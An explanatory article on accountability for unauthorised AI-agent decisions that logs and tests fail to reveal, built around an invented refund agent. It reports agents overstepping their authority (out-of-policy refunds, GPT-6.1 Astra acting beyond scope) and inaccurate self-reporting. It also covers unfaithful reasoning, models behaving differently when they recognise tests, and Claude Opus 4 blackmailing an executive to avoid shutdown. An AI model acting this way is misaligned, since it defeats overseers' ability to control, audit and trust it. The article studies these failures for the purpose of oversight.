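# Who is responsible for unauthorised automated decisions that logs and tests did not reveal

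## What an unsanctioned and unnoticed decision is

Organisations use automated systems to make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to pay a refund or when to order more stock. Some of these systems are AI agents, which use an AI model to carry out a task in several steps and act through tools such as email, payments or databases. An unsanctioned decision is one of a kind that nobody with the authority to do so had allowed the system to make, even if the system was technically able to make it. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the system may record it just like any other decision. Once someone notices, the organisation has to settle who should have prevented the decision, who has to explain it and who bears any resulting loss.

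The American business broadcaster CNBC reported two cases on 1 March 2026, which the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV relayed. In the first, a drinks maker produced hundreds of thousands of excess cans because an AI system didn't recognise their new holiday labels, treated them as a sign of an error and kept triggering production orders. In the second, IBM found a customer-service agent approving refunds outside policy. These approvals had brought in positive reviews, and the agent began basing its decisions on the reviews instead of the policy.

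Both cases rest on executives' accounts. John Bruggeman, head of information security at the technology firm CBTS, described the case of the cans, and the refund case comes from IBM. Știrile ProTV, which reported both, did not name either business or say how much money was lost. The cases illustrate how such a failure can happen, but not how often. The agents are no longer rare. In McKinsey figures that CNBC cited, 23% of companies were already scaling them up and another 39% were trying them out, mostly in a few functions.

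### The refund agent and its records

In an invented example, a retailer's refund agent makes 10,000 decisions a week. For each one, it reads a customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the refund policy, pays or refuses, and sends an email. The policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery and leaves later requests to a manager. The agent passed all the retailer's tests before launch, and one reviewer now checks its work. Five times a week, the agent breaks the policy by paying a late request without passing it to the manager. That is one decision in 2,000, or about 260 a year. The retailer's records show all 10,000 weekly decisions as successful.

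A decision here is a choice between courses of action, such as paying or refusing, that takes effect. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) write the word with an asterisk when a machine makes the choice, to distinguish an AI system's outputs from the decisions of the people around it. An AI system can produce an output without complete instructions for reaching it, so the people who built the system may not have foreseen or chosen that output.

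The log is the stored record of what a system did and when. For one late refund, it might accurately record the time, the order number, the instruction to the payment system and the reply that the payment went through. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out in *Beyond Task Completion* that an agent's usual log lists which tools the agent called and with what inputs, but not whether the action complied with policy.

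An error metric is a number that staff use to monitor a system's health, such as the share of requests that fail. The five late refunds do not change it, because the payment system did what the agent instructed. In a test, someone gives the system a case and checks whether the result matches the one they expected. A retailer that had tested only requests from the first 30 days would not have learned how the system handles a request on day 34.

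Engineers call it a silent failure when a system produces a wrong result, raises no error and records the result as normal operation. According to SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?*, a program that could not interpret a request used to return an error or do nothing, which showed the user that there was a problem, whereas an AI system tends to produce a confident answer anyway. Conventional programs also miscalculate without raising an error, so the contrast is too neat, but it does fit the drinks maker's case, in which an unfamiliar label led to more orders when it might have led to a halt.

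### Wrong, unsanctioned, unnoticed

A decision can be wrong, unsanctioned or unnoticed, and each can occur without the other two. It is wrong when the outcome does not suit the case, for instance when money goes to someone with no good claim to it. Whether it is unsanctioned depends on who had allowed the system to make decisions of that kind, and whether it is unnoticed depends on what the people who could correct it know. People who discover a late refund are likely to treat these three facts as one by saying that the agent "made a mistake nobody caught".

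An automated decision can be wrong without being unsanctioned or unnoticed. Starbucks spent nine months rolling out an AI tool for tracking stock, which it hoped would end product shortages. Workers complained that the tool confused oat milk with whole milk and sometimes failed to recognise other goods, SAN reported, and the company announced that it would remove the tool from every location. The tool made these errors while doing the job Starbucks had installed it to do, and staff noticed them.

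A decision can be unsanctioned without going unnoticed. Suppose a customer of the invented retailer asks for a refund on day 34 because she has been in hospital, and the agent pays at once. The manager reads the file the next morning and says she would have paid too. The outcome is right and the manager knows about it, but nobody had authorised the agent to make that choice.

Decisions that are sanctioned but unnoticed are the most common kind. For example, a customer returns a broken kettle on day 3, the agent refunds it under the policy, and no employee opens the file. Companies automate refunds largely because most of them do not need an employee's attention. Lack of human attention is a failure only when the decision required it.

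Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus have measured something close to the hospital case. They call it corrupt success, meaning that the agent reaches the correct end state but breaks the rules on the way. They had three models from 2025 attempt each task four times in τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop and an airline. τ-bench mainly scores whether the agent reached the correct end state. The researchers then had a model read each full transcript alongside the policy and apply six further checks, and they counted a success only if it passed all six. In the shop, these checks lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%. Across the models and both settings, 27% to 78% of apparent successes were corrupt.

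Those figures overstate how often an agent makes an unsanctioned decision. Most of the six checks cover how the agent dealt with the customer: whether it misstated the policy, invented a price, claimed an action it never carried out, left a question unanswered or ignored a stated wish. Only the policy compliance check tests whether the agent's actions followed the rules, so its failure rates are a closer measure of unsanctioned decisions. In the shop, GPT-5 failed that check in 9% of all its runs, Kimi in 27% and Mistral in 50%.

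The judge's verdicts are also open to some doubt because GPT-5 marked the transcripts, including its own. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand and agreed with the verdict in about 94% to 95% of them. That check covered only cases the judge had flagged, so it does not measure how many violations the judge missed. Despite these limits, the results show that a correct outcome is poor evidence that an agent followed its rules.

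### Permission and authority

A system has permission to do whatever its access technically allows, but it has authority to make a decision only if someone with the power to grant that authority has done so. The retailer's payment software accepts refunds on orders of any age, so the agent has permission to pay on day 34. It has no authority to make that decision, because the policy assigns it to the manager.

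What an agent can do and what it is authorised to do can easily differ, because different people tend to set them. An engineer connects the agent to the payment system, and an executive approves its use, perhaps without asking what the connection allows. Pluralsight's *AI accountability* (2026) lists a wrongly approved refund first among its examples of quiet failures and warns that the leader who approved an agent may not understand how much authority it received. The article gives no data for this, and Pluralsight sells technology training, so it has a commercial interest in raising the concern, but the problem it describes is plausible.

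This distinction makes the two CNBC cases look less alike. The refund agent's decisions were unsanctioned because the policy excluded them. The drinks maker's system is harder to classify. If the company had allowed it to order production runs, the surplus orders were a sanctioned kind of decision that the system repeatedly made badly. If the company had allowed it to order runs only to meet real demand, the surplus orders were unsanctioned.

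Whether a decision was sanctioned depends largely on how much detail the organisation gave when it described the decisions it was handing over. Mitchell Amador, who heads the security company Immunefi, told CNBC that many companies have never documented their processes, exceptions or limits. In such a company, there may be no correct answer to whether a given decision was sanctioned, and people will argue afterwards about what someone meant to allow.

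### Five ways of being responsible

Someone who asks "Who was responsible for the late refunds?" may want a cause, a job description, an explanation, a culprit or a payer. Porter and colleagues sort such questions using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The list below takes cause, role and liability from their scheme and adds accountability, meaning a duty to explain. Blame, as used in the list, is close to their "moral accountability".

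| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being a cause of what happened, though perhaps one of several | The agent's choice to pay helped bring about the late refund |
| Responsibility by role | Having the tasks and duties that go with a position | The reviewer has the job of checking refunds |
| Accountability | The duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | The head of customer service has to explain the five refunds to the board |
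| Blame | The judgement that a person deserves reproach for falling short of a standard | Colleagues reproach a manager who knew of the late refunds and let them continue |
| Liability | The legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty | The retailer has to compensate a customer whose refund the agent sent to a stranger |

Causal responsibility applies most widely. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. For the refund on day 34, the set contains the customer's request, the agent's choice to pay, the payment software that accepts old orders, and the executive's decision to put the agent to work with that access. Together these are enough to produce the payment, but if any one were missing, the rest would not be enough. Each is therefore a cause, and the test does not rank them.

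Whether a reviewer is one of the causes of an unauthorised refund depends on when they see it. If the refund needs their approval before it is paid, letting it through is a cause of the payment. If they see it only after it has been paid, missing it cannot have caused that payment, though it may help explain why another such refund was paid the following week.

It also matters what each person is supposed to be responsible for. The agent's payment, the executive's decision to deploy the agent and the reviewer's omission are separate occurrences, and the lost money is a consequence of them. Porter and colleagues distinguish these because a person can be responsible for one and not another. For example, the executive never saw the refund on day 34 but did see and sign the approval of the agent.

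On the York team's account, a person is open to blame only if they were a cause of the outcome, could in practice have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. The foresight requirement is difficult to apply to unnoticed decisions, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can deserve blame for what they had no means of seeing.

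Conversely, *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems that builds on the same scheme, notes that someone can be vicariously responsible for a harm without having contributed to it. The standard example is an employer who is liable for an employee's wrong.

The agent can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties, face liability or deserve blame, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act other than it does. The claim about choice is philosophical, and some would contest it. The practical result for the retailer is the same either way, because the agent has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose.

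The inquiry therefore returns to the people around the agent. Perhaps the retailer's testers should have tried a request from day 34, which would have exposed the problem before launch. But the tests may have been as good as tests can reasonably be, and the fault may lie with the executive who let the agent decide refunds with access to every old order, or with an arrangement that left one person to review 10,000 decisions a week. Normal log entries and passed tests don't establish which explanation is correct. Each one points to different people and calls for a different repair.

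## What logs record and what they miss

A manager who hears about a late refund will probably ask an engineer for the log. The agent's entry for the refund on day 34 might hold the six fields below. The entry is invented, but *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for giving agents access to other software, lists similar minimum fields.

| Field | Entry for the refund on day 34 | What it leaves open |
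|---|---|---|
| Caller | Refund agent | Who put the agent to work with this access |
| Task | Answer refund request, order 58213 | Whether the task included late requests |
| Permission used | Create refunds | Whether the agent had authority to make this one |
| Time | 12 May, 14:07 | How long after delivery the payment came |
| Outcome | Success, £40 paid | Whether the policy allowed the payment |
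| Error code | None | Whether anything other than a technical fault went wrong |

Every field in the entry is accurate and none is missing, but the manager can't tell from it whether the agent had authority to pay. She also needs the delivery date, which is in the order database, and the text of the policy that applied on 12 May. Together they show that the agent did not have authority, because 34 days is more than the 30 allowed. The order number in the entry lets her link the payment to the delivery, but nothing in the entry would have prompted anyone to look up the delivery date.

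In OpenPort's list, an action's outcome can be success, denied or failed. The reason code covers denials and protective limits, such as a cap on the number of requests. A successful action needs no reason code, although the decisions that cost the retailer money are the payments that go through.

Many logs show that an action happened but omit its details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database and leaves an entry recording only that it made a query. Nobody can reconstruct from that entry what the agent asked for or what came back. The paper therefore proposes measuring the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action.

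Even a detailed log entry can wrongly suggest that an action was approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand, through a server that issues a formal grant. On 4 March the agent sends an email, and its log refers to a grant. The server's log shows that an employee approved it, and the mail system's log shows delivery of the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. On 6 March the agent emails a press address. Its log shows that the same employee clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no grant for that email.

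Under the policy, only the email of 4 March had approval, but someone skimming the agent's log would see the employee's name on both entries and assume she had approved both emails. Zhao adds that even a valid grant does not show what the person who gave it understood or intended.

### Why error metrics stay clean

Error metrics are based on error codes, so they count what engineers have defined as an error. According to the monitoring company OpenObserve, the error field in a common format for AI records covers rate limits (too many requests), timeouts (the service took too long to answer) and content policy rejections. A crash also produces an error, but a late refund involves none of these events.

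Suppose that 1% of the retailer's 10,000 weekly requests fail for technical reasons. If the failures are independent, the weekly count will typically vary by about 10 around an average of 100. Even if the system counted the five late refunds as errors, they would raise the rate from 1% to 1.05%, and a person watching a chart would not notice. The metric could also be misleading if the retailer counts denied or incomplete requests as failures, because an agent that correctly passes late requests to the manager will then have a slightly higher failure rate than one that pays them.

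The checks behind a metric can be faulty. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent system with 827 automated governance checks. For months, 67 of them reported a pass without running, because the software looked for their code in the wrong place. In another case, a summary counted checks that had failed but not checks that had crashed, so it reported no problems.

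### Four ways a decision can leave no useful trace

Wu built and runs that system, which has about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results to one user. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026 he documented 22 incidents in which something had gone wrong while every automated indicator looked normal. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Most were technical faults rather than unauthorised decisions, but they show how records can mislead the people who rely on them.

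Sometimes the system does not record the event. One of Wu's jobs passed its tests but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule. It therefore left no log to search for errors. In Zhao's example, the firm's mail system shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A record can also be lost later. The firm in Zhao's example loses an hour of the approval server's log while moving its storage, so nobody can show whether one email was approved.

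More often, the system records the event as a success, as it did with the late refunds. In a more extreme incident from Wu, a stray character in some collected text caused a request to fail, and the error message ended up in the material that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although the company, which hosts AI models, had no such crisis. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and no test or alarm flagged it.

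Sometimes the record is accurate but nobody reads it. A component in Wu's system could not find a file it needed, so it switched to working without a filter and logged this. Nobody acted on the problem for five days. The retailer's databases similarly contain both refund dates and delivery dates. A single query comparing them would list all five late refunds every week, but no one has written it because no one suspects a problem.

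Finally, the record can be false. When the language model behind a weekly review failed, Wu's system filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. In the 60-day incident, backups to an external disk kept failing, and the tools Wu used to investigate returned no results. He took this to mean nothing was unusual, but the operating system had denied the tools access.

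Wu estimates that a person reading the system's output caught about 70% of these failures, and that the software's 4,286 tests caught almost none. He acknowledges that the figure for tests is low partly because of how he chose the cases, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. The study covers only one system and cannot include failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu and an AI model classified the incidents without an independent check, and the same model drafted the paper.

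The finding about human readers may not apply to refunds. Wu's user could see that a digest was shallow or had not arrived. The customer sees the result of a late refund, but has just received money and so has no reason to complain.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

False records do the most damage when an institution believes them over the people they concern. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to make up any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, but the Post Office generally treated its figures as debts and often as signs of theft. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

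In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave the High Court's judgment on the Horizon software in *Bates v Post Office*, a claim brought by 555 people. He found that bugs, errors and defects had repeatedly caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, so what looked like the sub-postmaster's own accounts could contain entries that someone else had made.

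Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry into the Post Office Horizon scandal, published his first volume of findings in July 2025. He concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. Williams also reported that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result.

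A rule of evidence made it easier to prosecute sub-postmasters. English criminal courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not. A 1984 statute had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform. A sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall then had to point to a fault in the system, but Fujitsu held the records of known faults.

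Reform has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025, but this did not itself change the law.

Horizon's faults were bugs in a conventional accounting system, not the actions of an AI agent exceeding its authority. In the late refunds case, unlike Horizon's, the records are accurate. A court could accept every entry in the retailer's log and still not know whether the agent had authority to pay. In both cases, the organisation holds the records and the person affected does not. If the retailer later accused a customer of obtaining a late refund dishonestly, she would have no access to the agent's log and no easy way to show that the agent had offered the money unprompted.

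### What developers publish about their agents

Logging is one of the better-documented parts of agent systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public artifacts about systems that act on a user's behalf: 46 research papers and 17 other items, including technical documentation, engineers' notes and governance frameworks. One coder judged whether each artifact clearly showed how certain functions worked.

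| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation: which software the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces: a history of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint placement: a pause or check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Validator independence: a checker separate from the agent, or with different evidence | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
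| Recovery: a way to undo or compensate for an action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability: a way for a person to challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The coder judged that checkpoints, independent validation and recovery each did not apply to one artifact. The "partly visible" counts are large because most artifacts mentioned human review, validation or rollback without explaining when the review took place, what the checker looked at or which effects someone could reverse. Clear limits on the agent's authority appeared in 17 of the 63 artifacts.

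Shi and DiFranzo argue that a company can end up showing people clearly what its agent did instead of giving them a way to stop or correct the agent. A log of the refund on day 34 would hardly help the manager if she couldn't recover the money or change the agent's instructions.

Their figures don't show how common these safeguards are. They chose only public artifacts with enough technical detail to examine, and a company may have a thorough appeals process that it has never described. Research papers also have little reason to discuss complaints, and none of the 46 clearly showed a way to contest an action. But the pattern also appeared in the 17 other items, of which 9 clearly showed traces and 1 clearly showed a checkpoint. No second coder checked the judgements, which is a weakness when so many fell into the middle category.

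### Whether better logging would solve the problem

Several proposals would add the missing context to logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) specifies a log of who approved an action, what they saw when they approved it and what authority one agent passed to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would also record the instruction behind the action and the policy rule that applied. It warns that such a detailed log may contain personal data and details of access rights, which makes it a valuable target for thieves.

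A log field for the policy rule would expose the late refunds, but filling it in would require software that compares each refund with the 30-day limit. A retailer with such software could run it before payment and stop any late refund. Most of the improvement would therefore come from the comparison, not from logging its result.

Engineers can also protect a log against tampering by signing each entry and including in it a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if someone alters an old entry. Zhao shows why this does not make a log complete. Suppose an agent's log for one month lists two approved emails. Those may be the only emails the agent sent, or it may also have sent an unapproved email that never reached the log. The log and its signatures would be the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only this log cannot confirm that every email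 had approval.

Zhao proposes a second record that the agent and its operators do not control, such as the mail system's own log. He cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A chain of codes over that log flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The retailer could use the payment provider's records as its second record. They would show whether the agent had paid refunds missing from its log, but not whether the policy allowed them.

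*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for working out which of several cooperating agents, machines or people were responsible for a bad outcome. Each participant signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system stores these messages in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After a bad outcome, it traces the messages that led there and discards any whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns the events without particular messages to see whether the outcome would still have happened.

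Audita gives each participant a score between 0 and 1. Suppose X is a smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome while another set, W, stayed as it was. The score is then 1 divided by the total number of messages in X and W. A single command scores 1 if removing it alone would have prevented the outcome. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, only removing both would have prevented it, so each scores ½. Audita also reports each participant's duties and whether the participant broke them.

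Du and Chen tested Audita, a method for assigning responsibility, on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, with faults added deliberately. In each group, one model planned, three solved, one combined the answers and one checked. They measured a method's error as the total difference between its responsibility scores and the true ones. Audita's error was 0.170 when it could see the correct answer to the problem and 0.159 when it could not. The best of the other existing methods had an error of 0.223, and a language model acting as judge had 0.589. In 138 of 145 bad outcomes, both a solver and the model that combined the answers were responsible according to the true scores, but the judge could name only one model.

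Du and Chen also tested the record against tampering in simulated factory accidents. When they inserted forged entries into an unsigned copy, the method assigned blame to an innocent participant in all 450 attempts. When the record was signed, the forgeries had no effect. Deleting entries made the scores less certain, but the system flagged each deletion.

These results support better logging, but all the evidence is simulated, and the method works best when engineers can rerun the events exactly. That is rarely possible with a commercial model that another company hosts. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the communication out of the logs, the logs no longer showed part of the responsibility. On 184 ordinary logs of the kind most companies have, which nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 41% of the time, while language-model judges did so between 41% and 51% of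 the time.

Audita can find a breach only by comparing conduct with duties registered beforehand. When Du and Chen kept the facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. If the retailer had registered "refund only within 30 days", Audita would find a breach when the agent gave a refund on day 34. If it had registered "resolve refund requests", the same record would show no breach. Better logging can establish what happened and who contributed to it, but the retailer has to decide separately what it allowed the agent to do.

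### Whether a model's own reasoning explains its decision

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store that text with the log. But the text may leave out the real reason the agent paid on day 34. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how reliable such text is by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

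Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a monitor reading a model's reasoning generally detected misbehaviour better than one that saw only its actions. But an agent can give a reason that has nothing to do with the task. In one of Wu's incidents from 2026, a user asked about software design, and the model replied that it had received a task to follow up a system alert. Nobody had given it that task. The model had treated an old alert left in the conversation as an instruction. Agent Flight Recorder deliberately records the action the model proposed but not the reasoning behind it. An investigator can reasonably use stored reasoning to decide where to look, but should want other evidence before accepting it as the cause.

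### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act makes some logging compulsory for high-risk systems, including certain systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep any logs it controls. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

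The EU AI Act's record-keeping duties do not apply yet, although Du and Chen describe them as already in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Zhao, who gives these dates for Article 12, points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 and still have no record showing that a given decision was authorised.

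The retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside these rules, since ordinary refunds are not among the listed uses. If the retailer adopted the six-month minimum anyway, it would lose evidence of any problem that took longer than that to notice. At five late refunds a week, a manager who noticed the pattern after a year would find log entries for about 130 of the 260 refunds.

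## What testing can and cannot show

The retailer's refund agent passed every test before launch. The testing may have been careless, but a careful tester could also have missed the late refunds. A passed test shows only that the agent handled one case as the tester expected on the day of the test. Tests can miss a failure because it is too rare to turn up in the test cases, breaks no rule the testers knew about, or doesn't exist until after launch.

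### Rare failures

Suppose the agent has the same chance, p, of making an unsanctioned decision on every request, and the testers run n requests. The chance that it makes no such decision on a single request is 1 − p. If the requests are independent, the chance that it makes none in the whole test is (1 − p)ⁿ.

After n clean results, the testers want to know how high p could still be. They usually find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence. To find this value, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

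The refund agent breaks the policy once in 2,000 decisions. A suite of 500 cases would miss this about 78% of the time (0.9995⁵⁰⁰). After a clean run, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. At 10,000 decisions a week, the retailer could not rule out 60 unsanctioned refunds a week, twelve times the actual average of five.

| Clean tests | Chance of a clean run if 1 decision in 2,000 is bad | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad decisions a week at that bound |
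|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 1 in 167 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 37% | 1 in 667 | 15 |
| 6,000 | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| 30,000 | Almost zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

These figures hold only if the test cases are a random sample of the requests the agent will receive. Even a million clean tests on requests from the first 30 days would give no upper bound on how often the agent pays late requests. The tests must also be independent, so fifty rewordings of one request do not count as fifty tests. The failure rate has to stay constant, and the testers have to recognise a failure when they see one.

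Aircraft engineers have known about this limit for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined a requirement that software have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at that rate, engineers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

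Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain are harder to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extrapolated the trend to the reliability that flight requires and estimated that finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years.

The retailer's task is much easier. A computer could run 6,000 refund requests fairly quickly, but someone also has to check whether each decision was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program. At two minutes a case, checking them all would take one person 200 hours.

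Testing has a related limit if the retailer relies on the agent's confidence, for instance by letting it pay when it is at least 95% sure and sending other requests to the manager. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that the smallest calibration error an auditor can reliably measure is roughly proportional to the cube root of Lε/m. Here ε is the model's error rate, m is the number of tests with known answers, and L is how sharply the calibration error can change between one confidence level and the next.

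The smallest calibration error that a fixed number of tests can measure is proportional to the cube root of the model's error rate, so making errors eight times rarer only halves it. Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit, which is true if the auditor wants precision in proportion to the error rate. In absolute terms, the same number of tests can measure smaller calibration errors as the model improves.

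Wang also finds a threshold at about one expected error in the tests (m × ε ≈ 1), which is about 2,000 tests for a model that errs once in 2,000 cases. With far fewer tests, no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate. The paper is a single-author preprint. Its theorems concern confidence rather than broken rules, so they don't apply directly to late refunds. The rule of three leads to a similar conclusion more simply, since 2,000 random tests would still miss the late refunds 37% of the time.

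### Knowing the right answer

Software engineers call the source of a test's correct answer an oracle. The oracle problem arises when testers have no such source, or none that is practical to consult for every case.

Suppose an order arrives in two parcels, on 1 May and 11 May, and the customer asks for a full refund on 4 June. That is 34 days after the first delivery and 24 days after the second. The policy does not mention split orders, so a tester can run this case but cannot mark the agent's decision as a pass or a failure. It would help to ask someone with authority over the policy which date counts, and to record the answer.

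Testers can also choose the wrong criterion for passing a test. If the criterion is a satisfied customer, an agent that pays on day 34 passes. The corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues reported passed τ-bench for a similar reason.

Companies sometimes ask a second AI model to grade the first, which saves labour but does not supply a correct answer to grade against. Wang proves a version of this for calibration. Imagine two situations in which a model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but its confidence is justified in only one of them. A judge that sees only the questions and the model's output has to give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one, however many questions the model is asked.

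This is a worst-case result, and a capable judge may often be right because of its general knowledge of the subject. But general knowledge doesn't include whether this retailer's limit is 30 days or 60, so the judge would need the written policy, as the judge in Cao and colleagues' study had.

When testers don't know the right decision, they can compare the agent's decisions with each other. If the agent refuses a request made on day 20 but pays an otherwise identical one made on day 40, something is wrong whatever the time limit is. Translating a request into Spanish also shouldn't change the decision. These comparisons find inconsistency, but an agent that paid every late request in every language would pass them.

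### Failures that develop after release

New inputs can cause failures that did not exist when the system was tested. The drinks maker's system may have handled every label correctly until the holiday labels arrived. A policy change can also make an agent's decisions wrong, even if the agent behaves as it did before. If the retailer cuts its refund period to 14 days but nobody updates the agent, a payment on day 20 that used to be correct becomes unauthorised. The old tests will still pass because their expected answers are also out of date.

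The effects of feedback are harder to anticipate. In the IBM case, the agent began following customers' reviews instead of the policy. It had no reviews to learn from at launch, so a test that day would not have revealed the problem. Testers would have had to suspect that reviews could influence refunds, then simulate weeks of customers and reviews.

Wang suggests treating an audit as something that expires. Its useful life is the error the organisation can tolerate divided by the rate at which performance drifts. If the retailer could tolerate five more late refunds a week and the weekly number rose by one each month, a test result would last about five months. The retailer cannot know the rate of drift at launch, so it has to keep checking, for example by reviewing a random sample of live decisions.

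### Models that recognise a test

Testing also relies on an agent behaving the same way in a test as it does in real use. An AI model may detect signs of a test, such as a customer named "Test User" or several orders placed in the same minute, and act differently. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92%.

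A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it affects what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models an invented office job in which they learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so the figures do not prove that its belief caused the difference. Claude Opus 4 is also an old model by now. If belief did cause the difference, a gap that large would make test results nearly useless for predicting what the model does in real use.

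If the refund agent behaved like this, 6,000 tests without a failure would show that it rarely fails in tests, but not that it rarely fails in real use. The retailer can reduce the risk by testing with copies of real requests, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details.

### How tests caught OpenAI's model exceeding its authority

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the company's tests had found unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, so testers who relied on those accounts could have missed some of the problem.

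According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between the two, since an agent that keeps going past obstacles may also keep going past a limit that someone set deliberately. A retailer could face the same trade-off. If it rewards its agent for resolving requests without help, the agent may pass fewer late requests to the manager.

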